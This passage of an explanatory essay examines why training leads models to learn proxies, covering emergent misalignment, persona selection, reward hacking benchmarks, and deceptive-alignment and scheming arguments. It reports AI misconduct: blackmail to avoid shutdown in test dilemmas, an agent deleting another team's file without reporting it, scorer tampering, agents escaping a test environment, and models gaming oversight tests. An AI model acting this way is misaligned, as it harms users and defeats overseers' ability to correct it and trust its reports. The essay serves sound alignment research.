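When the coin is always at the right-hand end, a global search would find a tie between seeking the coin and running right, as in the three-bit problem. A preference for short programs could easily break that tie in favour of running right.

More information can lead an agent to learn the intended goal instead. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to infer two possible rewards from the training levels and from new levels explored without reward. A person could then look at an example of each and choose the right one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the moved coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, up from 59.1 per cent. It also turned back for coins that the original agent left behind.

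If a few training levels separate the cheese from the corner, a global search could do better. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has a slightly lower average reward than one that goes to the cheese, so a search that found the policy with exactly the highest average would reject it, even if only one level in 100,000 separated the two. Unlike many of the classifiers that relied on shortcuts, the mouse can't make up for this by memorising the exceptions, because the game keeps generating new levels. So where ordinary training failed despite having some of these levels, a better policy existed and training didn't find it.

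Greed is only one possible reason for that. The theorem about average reward applies to any method that stops within a certain distance of the best result, which is the weaker condition Yudkowsky called "bounded". Drawing policies at random until one is good enough meets this condition. Even an exhaustive search would have to estimate each policy's average reward from a sample of levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a sample of 1,000 will contain none 99 times out of 100, and the policies will tie again.

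The comparison between training methods points more strongly to the levels as the cause of the failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, PPO, with and without the adversary. The weight updates were equally local and greedy both times, but the agent learned the intended goal once it saw enough of the right levels. None of these studies trained the same agents with a global search, so we can't tell from them how much greedy search contributed to the failures.

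### From mazes to large models

Small agents are useful because researchers can control everything about their training. Brown and Young could compare more than a hundred training sequences and test every agent on 276 pairs of objects, which would be hard with the largest language models. The experiments also confirm that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal.

The percentages are less likely to carry over. Even among these simple games, the share of distinguishing levels needed for ordinary training to work ranged from about 1 to 10 per cent. Regret-based training also requires that developers can train the agent in the distinguishing situations and that their reward is correct there. These conditions are easy to meet in a maze. A path-finding algorithm can also calculate the best possible result in a maze, but no such algorithm exists for the best possible answer to an open-ended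 question.

The agents also started with random weights and had to learn from pixels or a simple grid what a coin or a piece of cheese was. A pretrained language model already has many such concepts, so the CoinRun agent is weak evidence about whether such a model would learn proxies first. It is also weak evidence about networks that plan. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour and say that their experiments don't show whether an agent carries out its own search, as Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers do.

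Brown and Young's experiment is closer to how developers train large models, which also go through several stages with different objectives. If the maze results carry over, a preference that a model learns in one stage could survive the next whenever it doesn't worsen the model's performance on the new training data.

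## What fine-tuning finds in language models

Fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a language model after pretraining, starts from weights that already encode a great deal about doctors, lies, cruelty and good manners, whereas the maze agents started from random weights. The search is still local and should still settle near its starting point, but different solutions are nearby. A small change to a pretrained model can make it sarcastic or malicious in every conversation, so gradient descent may most easily reach a broad character trait instead of a surface feature like grass.

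### Bad advice in one field

Betley and colleagues found the best-known example in 2025. They fine-tuned a chat model to write code with security holes, and its answers in unrelated conversations began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow field misbehaves in many others. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result.

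The early models also gave many incoherent answers. With new datasets, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) raised the share of coherent answers from 67 to 99 per cent and produced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) then asked why training doesn't produce a model that does only the narrow task.

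Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write ordinary medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 of the wrong answers. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on new medical questions about 60 per cent of the time. Another language model rated about 40 per cent of its answers to general, open-ended questions as misaligned. Answers from models like this one tend towards caricature. One recommends unnecessary surgery as a way for a doctor to earn more, and another says AIs are superior to people.

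Fine-tuning on quite different datasets produces nearly the same change inside the model. At each layer, the 14-billion-parameter models used in this work represent their current state as a list of 5,120 numbers. Subtracting the average list for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones gives a direction. Adding this direction to a normal model's activity makes the model misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model restores good behaviour. In slides for a talk on this work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) report that the directions from different misaligned models have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. Removing a direction taken from one model also repaired models fine-tuned on other datasets.

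### Forcing the narrow solution

A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well is possible, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce one. The researchers first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. Diluting the bad advice twelve to one removed the general misalignment, but the model then hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

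They succeeded by adding a penalty for changes in behaviour outside medicine:

loss = error on the bad medical answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and in one set-up the best value was a million.

| Training data | Bad medical advice (per cent) | Misaligned answers to general questions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60 | About 40 |
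| Diluted twelve to one with good advice on other subjects | Under 5 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65 | 0 |

A weaker penalty sometimes hid the broad trait without removing it. Such a model gave no misaligned answers at first, but it did when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made.

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions in three forms of fine-tuning, each of which altered only the 24th of the model's 48 layers. The simplest added a steering vector, a list of numbers learned in training, to the layer's activity. The other two used LoRA adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. A LoRA adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product AB of two much thinner matrices.

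To measure efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one even when they gave the narrow one its best factor, and it usually did so with a smaller change to the model. To measure stability, they mixed each learned change x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

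At ε = 0 the change is intact, and at ε = 0.5 about 87 per cent of it remains alongside the noise. At any given noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the broad one's for the steering vector and both adapters.

When the penalty was removed and training continued on the same medical data, models that had learned the narrow solution became broadly misaligned again.

### Why the broad solution wins

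This return means that, without the penalty, there is a downhill path from the narrow solution to the broad one. The broad solution also has the lower training loss, so a global search choosing between the two would select it as well. Emergent misalignment is therefore not a case of greedy training stopping at a poor solution when a better one lies elsewhere. However, the search that found the narrow solution also had to satisfy the penalty, which would normally have raised its loss on the medical data, so a better narrow solution may exist that nobody has found.

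Surprisingly, the broadly misaligned model is better at giving bad *medical* advice than the narrow one. One hypothesis is that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and has a high loss when it gets this wrong. Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The narrow model does the same for 95 per cent of the questions. It misclassifies the other 5 per cent as non-medical, for example by treating a question about jaw pain as dentistry, and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01. Its loss on those questions is 4.6, which raises its average loss to 0.33, about three times that of the broad model.

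The broad model's breadth doesn't raise its training loss, because all the training questions are medical. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data would raise that loss, yet the broad misalignment survived a mixture with five parts good advice to one part bad. However, a model could give good advice on the subjects in the mixture and still answer the general test questions badly without raising its loss. This resembles the mazes in which every door was red, except that here the easily reached solution is the more abstract one.

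If the training path were responsible, other paths should sometimes produce a model that fits the narrow data equally well but behaves better elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such models by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They could also partly predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour on particular questions from the original model's internal activity on those questions. Both results suggest that the outcome depends more on what the model learned in pretraining than on the path of fine-tuning. But every run used gradient descent, so a very different search method might still lead to a different outcome.

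Soligo and colleagues say in their slides that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that nobody has tested whether the measures predict how a new model will generalise. They also say that they have no pretraining experiments to back their hypotheses about pretraining.

The effect may also be less solid than the first results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. In the first experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this apparent effect came from a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, the researchers could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and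 it is still unclear why narrow data generalise so broadly. A trait that further training can switch on and off also fits poorly with the lasting goals described in the greed argument.

### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a broad trait might be so easy to learn. To predict text by and about people, a language model has to learn to simulate characters, including real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who adds security holes to a customer's code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that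 kind of person.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that after pretraining the Assistant has a 99 per cent probability of being honest and a 1 per cent probability of being malicious. An honest assistant gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of medical questions, and a malicious one to 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34 per cent after one harmful example and to 96 per cent after two. Now suppose there is also a character who is honest about everything except medicine, and who starts out a hundred times less probable than the malicious one. Both characters give harmful medical answers at the same rate, so the narrow one stays a hundred times less probable however many such answers the model trains on. Only the prior from pretraining separates them, as in the three-bit problem when the shortcut was always right.

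Inoculation prompting is good evidence for this account. When researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the user's prompts to ask for it explicitly, the model does not become broadly misaligned. The search and the code are unchanged, but writing insecure code on request is weak evidence of the writer's character. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the nineteenth century.

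Inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature that controls emergent misalignment more strongly than any other they identified. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had.

Marks and colleagues expect deep learning to tend to reuse such machinery rather than build new goals from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. If they are right, it may be an advantage that gradient descent searches locally. A global search over all possible weights, scored only on the post-training conversations, could return anything that produced the right conversations, however far it was from the characters learned in pretraining.

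Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go become very good at pursuing a goal without any characters to borrow, so long enough post-training might also give a language model goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues expect this to become more of a concern as post-training grows, although they did not find their account a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. Their evidence from inside the models may also be lopsided, because researchers may recognise features reused from pretraining more easily than new ones.

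Some behaviour is hard to reconcile with the account. In one test, the researchers wrote a user's message that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. This bias was consistent across 50 versions of the message, and the pretrained model didn't show it. Yet the model was writing the user's turn, where the Assistant isn't speaking. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think results like this settle the matter.

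They also describe how a system could deceive without any deceitful character. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch from a character whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. The second character honestly doesn't know, and the mechanism that switches between them has no personality to examine.

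### Training for good traits

A few good examples might make a model broadly better, just as a few bad ones can make it broadly worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 fields. They devoted 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning to these conversations and compared that model with one that had the same amount of training without them.

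The trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. A stricter experiment used only health conversations for the 5 per cent, and the resulting model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. A model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests, so overlap between the training and the tests doesn't explain the gains.

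The improvements were also fairly durable. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model with beneficial-trait training kept better alignment scores, and its scores fell less than the other model's. Persistence through later training is a danger when the greed argument applies to a proxy, but it is useful when developers want the trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not yet isolated the cause.

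Despite these results, most of what alignment tests measure varies separately. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of about 0.11. There is some shared tendency, since the largest common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance.

### Good behaviour and the reasons for it

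A model trained on good examples can also learn very little beyond them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model acting as a company's agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. Training on responses in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better. The researchers then built a quite different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

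| Fine-tuning data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3 |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude produced it by drafting responses and then rewriting them to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent.

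A low score on these tests did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on synthetic dilemmas and hardly ever blackmails anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

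Behaving well only when a situation resembles the test is itself a shortcut. Training on bad medical advice affected behavior in general, whereas training on good conduct in dilemmas improved behavior only in similar situations. The persona selection model suggests a reason, though nobody has tested it directly. Nearly any character would refuse to blackmail someone, so a refusal is weak evidence of the Assistant's character. Subtly harmful medical advice is much stronger evidence, because decent people rarely give it. An explanation of *why* blackmail is wrong also fits fewer characters than a refusal alone.

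Training on documents can also change the prior. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, none of which showed the test situation. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think the original failures occurred because safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so in unfamiliar settings the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

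Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that combining them with the principles behind the behaviour seems to work best. But it is still hard to predict whether a given set of examples will teach a model a trait or a local habit. In all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons, the researchers changed the data and kept gradient descent, so the results show how much the data can do but don't measure the effect of the search.

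### Cheating in current models

In the experiments so far, the models learned from examples or rewards that favoured the behaviour their trainers chose to teach. Much of a current model's training is reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, and the scoring can have loopholes. Models that learn to exploit these loopholes may also cheat on new tasks. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

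The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the figures for Anthropic's models and for the two worst.

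| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

When a model cheats, the fault is in the reward rather than in greedy search. If a reward checks only how much space is free, deleting someone else's file earns full marks, and a global search for the highest reward would not rule it out. The search method can still affect whether training comes across a loophole. Models trained with evolution strategies never exploited a length reward that models trained with GRPO sometimes did, though both methods are local.

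Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a similar point about models rewarded only for correct final answers. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward so well in training that real reasoning adds nothing. The shortcut then achieves the best possible score, so it is a global optimum and not a trap for local search. If the shortcut works on a share η of the kinds of problem a model might meet, and its average loss on the rest is at least δ, the model's overall loss is at least (1 − η)δ, however many more examples of the same kind it trains on. Rewarding each correct reasoning step can rule out the shortcut.

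To explain why training produces the shortcut rather than reasoning that scores equally well, they need a second assumption, that the shortcut is much easier to learn. They define ease by how many examples gradient-based training needs. As in the compression account of shortcuts, the measure of difficulty therefore already includes any bias of the search, and the theory can't be used to determine how large that bias is.

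The developers of the models Gray Swan tested all use some form of gradient descent, so that alone can't explain why one model cheats in fewer than 1 per cent of runs and another in more than 60. Three of the models in the table come from a single company, and their rates run from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The likelier explanations are differences in how carefully developers close loopholes in their training tasks, in what else they reward, and in the later training that discourages cheating. The models also differ in size and ability, and companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate these causes. The results don't rule out a smaller effect of greedy search on every model's rate.

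Low reported rates of cheating may also be underestimates. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts as lower bounds because the language model that checks the transcripts may miss some cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks in which an agent could cheat, for example by skipping a verification step or altering the function that evaluates its work. Simple repairs to the test environments removed 87.7 per cent of the exploits without lowering the models' success on the tasks. In 72 per cent of the cases of cheating, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

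Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses reward hacking only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, these models have learned something narrower than honesty, and testing them only on tasks they can solve would not reveal it.

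## Whether a model that understands its training keeps its proxy

Some models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve honestly, and a narrow habit may be enough to explain that. A more capable model could also work out that it is in training and what the training rewards, and choose its behaviour accordingly. A model with this knowledge, which alignment researchers call situational awareness, might get more reward by pursuing it directly than by following an early proxy, and training would then replace the proxy. Or the model might keep the proxy and behave well only so that training doesn't change it, which is what Ruthenis's argument concludes.

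### Does rewarding a model teach it to seek reward?

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents that care mainly about reward. Turner's reason is that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But no update has strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button, so the robot has no motive to seize it.

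Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce one because, as with the red doors, the selection equally favours anything that coincides with reward.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the example of the diamond in the vault, disagreed in the comments. He accepted that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy, but doubted that this changes much. He argued that once an agent understands the world well, "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task", because few rewards match the task perfectly. Gradient descent should therefore move towards the first strategy over time. In his view, if one model has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training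 to find it, although the shape of the loss surface can sometimes prevent this.

Christiano also pointed to GPT-3. Language models are trained by local, greedy search, yet they went from learning statistical associations between words to learning their meanings. It is hard to see how they could have done this if gradient descent could never produce a kind of thinking that the network wasn't already doing.

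Turner replied that a language model in pretraining has an easier problem. Pretraining supplies the correct next word every time, so the gradient raises that word's probability even if the model gave it almost none. An agent trained by reward learns only from the actions it takes. Turner imagines an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100 at the end. If the agent never enters the maze, no update strengthens a tendency to seek blueberries. An agent that understood its own training might stay out deliberately, because learning to seek blueberries would lead it to collect fewer raspberries.

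Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward. The commenter bet that existing planning algorithms would go for the blueberry. A defender of Turner answered that such an agent still chooses according to its learned values, which may not match the reward.

The two sides are partly talking about different situations. Where pursuing reward earns more than doing the task, the reward is flawed, and a global search would end up in the same place as gradient descent. Where both earn the same, reward doesn't distinguish between them. Only the blueberry example depends on the search being local, because a search that evaluated every policy would include the one that walks through the maze. Christiano thought this kind of exploration was rarely the obstacle, since reward and the task already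 diverge in ordinary work. An agent that is sometimes rewarded for pleasing an imperfect grader can discover this without entering a maze.

In 2025, Turner withdrew part of the argument. That part assumed that an agent learns about reward late, after it has acquired other motives, as people do. But a language model's pretraining text includes a lot about reward and about AIs that pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

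Turner also says, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that the 2022 argument was never about the kind of cheating that language models commonly do. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended solution, and it can do this without caring about reward for its own sake. Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that gradually led it towards doing so.

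### Three ways to satisfy the same training

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes a stronger assumption than either of them. It supposes that training is so varied that only a model that fully understands the objective can score well. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right would score poorly in such training. A proxy could then survive only in a model that understood the objective and pursued it as a means to some other goal. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all earn a perfect score.

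| Kind of model | What it cares about | How training could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The objective itself, stored in its weights | By perfecting the proxies before the model understands its training |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever the trainers turn out to want | By replacing the proxies with a pointer to what the model knows about the objective |
| Deceptively aligned | Some other long-term goal | By extending the proxies into long-term goals |

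Hubinger first supposes that path dependence is high, so training produces the model with the shortest and steepest path from an early network full of proxies. Perfecting the proxies is slow because once a proxy works in most cases, each further correction improves the score in only a few. Learning more about the world still improves the score in many cases, so the model's knowledge of the objective becomes more accurate than its proxies.

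A pointer to that knowledge would close the gap, but training has to make it point to the right thing. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but can be the person who hatched it. A model might similarly point to what a particular person says or what a particular computer records, and training would have to correct each such mistake separately.

Hubinger thinks an easier change is to extend the model's proxy goal indefinitely, beyond the current task. If the model understands training and its goal is to collect gold coins indefinitely, it has a reason to do exactly what training rewards until it can collect them freely. All of its knowledge about the objective then improves its score at once. From that point, it would behave the same in training whether its goal was coins or stamps, so the gradient no longer corrects the goal.

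In the other case, path dependence is low and training always ends at the solution that its inductive bias favours. Hubinger considers two likely parts of that bias, simplicity and speed. If the objective is complicated, simplicity favours a deceptive model, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to play along, while an internally aligned model has to store the whole objective. But a deceptive model is slower, because for each task it has to work out that playing along serves its goal.

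If the final model doesn't depend on the path training takes, the argument for deception doesn't rely on greedy search, because a global search with the same bias toward simple solutions would find the same model. Hubinger expects deception to be the default outcome of machine learning, so on this view it is a danger whether or not greedy steps matter.

### Whether each small step pays

*Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, examines the high path-dependence case more closely. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later. One way this might happen is that a model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term proxy, then learns about its training and sees that good behaviour protects the proxy. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks it doesn't explain why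 training on short tasks would produce goals that extend beyond them. Developers can also penalise such goals before the model knows enough to hide them, although a pretrained model may know enough very early.

The other route is the "nearest max-reward goal" argument:

1. When the model becomes situationally aware, its goal is probably a proxy that earns less than the maximum reward.
2. The model now knows enough to earn the maximum by playing along.
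3. The easiest change that gets it there is to turn it into a schemer.
4. Gradient descent therefore makes it a schemer.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Carlsmith's main objection is that gradient descent searches greedily, so it can reach a long-term goal only if each small step towards that goal raises the reward, and it is unclear whether slightly more concern for the future would do so.

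Suppose a model can gain one gold coin now by breaking a rule, which lowers its training reward, or expect ten coins later if it obeys. If it weights later coins by w and always takes the better deal, it obeys only when 10w is greater than 1. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 then doesn't change its behavior, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't move w toward 0.2, where the model would obey. Suppose instead that the model chooses at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the value of each option. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 now makes it obey about 29 per cent of the time instead of 27, and gradient descent can keep raising w until the model reliably obeys. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such smooth transitions. A model that also had to develop new mechanisms for long-term planning would need more steps before any of them increased its reward.

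If the slope does exist, a goal that would motivate scheming is probably close to wherever the model is, because a great many long-term goals would do so. Carlsmith compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant to any house is probably Chinese. He adds in a footnote that this inference fails if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. Scheming goals may be clustered like that, since a model focused on the current task would have to start caring about the future to reach any of them.

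The intended goal also has an advantage, because earlier training rewarded it. A model trained to collect gold coins might have learned to collect round gold things. Narrowing "round gold things" to "gold coins" looks at least as easy as making the model want round gold things forever. The advantage grows if the model has many habits and patterns of attention instead of a single stored goal. Those would all be directed at the current task, and gradient descent would have to redirect all of them.

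Carlsmith is fairly worried by the two routes together but not convinced by either. He leans against Hubinger's low path-dependence case because he thinks a schemer's extra reasoning probably hurts it more than its simpler goal helps it, though neither may matter much.

### Several motives, one score

Each of the arguments so far favours a different motive. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put them in one framework. They treat a model's behaviour as the product of many patterns of computation, each of which gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. They predict a model's motives by working out which motives would cause their own selection, then asking which of those were likely before selection.

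Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, and one of the tests contains an error. An agent that wants to write correct code fails that test. Three other kinds of agent pass it: one that wants reward, a schemer that wants to stay in use, and one with several narrow drives, such as passing whatever tests it can see and pleasing the reward model. All three can earn the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't determine which of them training produces. That depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which cover everything else that makes one motive more likely than another.

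| Motive | What favours it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | One simple goal works in every task | There are far fewer such goals than scheming ones |
| Scheming | Almost any long-term goal will do | It takes extra reasoning |
| A mixture of narrow drives | Each drive is quick to apply and has to fit only some tasks | It copes badly with new kinds of task |
| The intended goal | The model knows it from pretraining and from its developers' instructions | It loses reward wherever the reward is flawed |

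Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds an argument against expecting models to scheme. A schemer needs a computation that checks whether good behaviour still serves its real goal. If good behaviour serves that goal throughout training, the check never affects the score and may gradually disappear, leaving a model that just pursues reward. Further training would then have removed an old proxy even though the proxy never lowered the reward.

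The same essay warns that reward is not the only alternative, because a model might instead want to keep its influence over what the deployed system does, even if that means less reward. Developers can look for reward-seekers by giving a model real control over its own reward in an isolated container and seeing whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that wants influence would decline, because it would expect developers to withdraw models that accept. Removing every model that fails the test could therefore select for influence-seekers, which are harder to detect.

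Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the maximum in practice. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some forms of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. This is the same effect as in Turner's blueberry example, but in models that developers release. The intended goal can therefore survive a somewhat flawed reward.

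### How the starting point decides a tie

With a global search, a tie has to be broken by some rule. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how gradient descent on reward breaks it without one. The model consists of a few competing motives, each with a probability of controlling an attempt. For each motive, the gradient on the number that sets its probability is

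probability of the motive × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Suppose an aligned motive starts with a probability of 6 per cent and a misaligned one with 4 per cent. Both always succeed in training, for a reward of 1, and the remaining 90 per cent of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.1, so each success beats the average by 0.9. The aligned motive therefore gets a push of 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and the misaligned one a push of 0.036. The aligned motive grows faster because the model uses it more often, and its lead keeps widening. When failures are down to 1 per cent of attempts, the aligned motive controls about 91 per cent and the misaligned one about 8 per cent. Reversing the starting probabilities would reverse this result, but the reward curves during training would look identical.

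Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point often ended with different motives winning, depending on which motive came up in the first few steps.

The result changes when cheating earns more than honest work. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and cheating always earns the full reward. If a model is honest in 99 per cent of attempts and cheats in 1 per cent, training pushes it towards cheating with a strength of only about 0.002. But the push grows as cheating becomes more common, and with exact gradients and enough training the model always ends up cheating. Starting out mostly honest only delays this, much as Christiano would expect. When training relies on sampled attempts, however, it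 may never encounter any cheating to reinforce. If the model cheats once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case.

Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) in which language models behaved similarly, but the researchers had built the competing motives into those models.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

Geodesic's motives have fixed abilities. The toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) lets the model get better at a task with or without thinking about reward. Each attempt either involves reasoning about what earns reward or doesn't, and the expected reward is

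pR + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability of reasoning about reward, R is the average reward of attempts that do, and L is the average reward of those that don't. L measures local skill, the habits that work in one particular environment. The model stores p, R and L as log-odds, such as ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps them between 0 and 1. The gradients are then

on the log-odds of p: p(1 − p)(R − L)

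on the log-odds of L: (1 − p)L(1 − L)

Suppose p = 0.01, R = 0.6 and L = 0.4, so reasoning about reward helps but the model seldom does it. The first gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002, and the second is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24. The gradient on local skill is therefore about 120 times as large. If each quantity changes at the speed of its gradient, L catches up with R while p is still almost exactly 0.01. After that, attempts that involve reasoning about reward do worse than the others, and training makes them rarer.

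The outcome here depends on the search being greedy. Both R and L can rise to 1, so the model can reach a perfect score either way, and a global search would rank the two equally. Gradient descent favours the habits that the model already uses most, even though reasoning about reward was the better strategy at the start.

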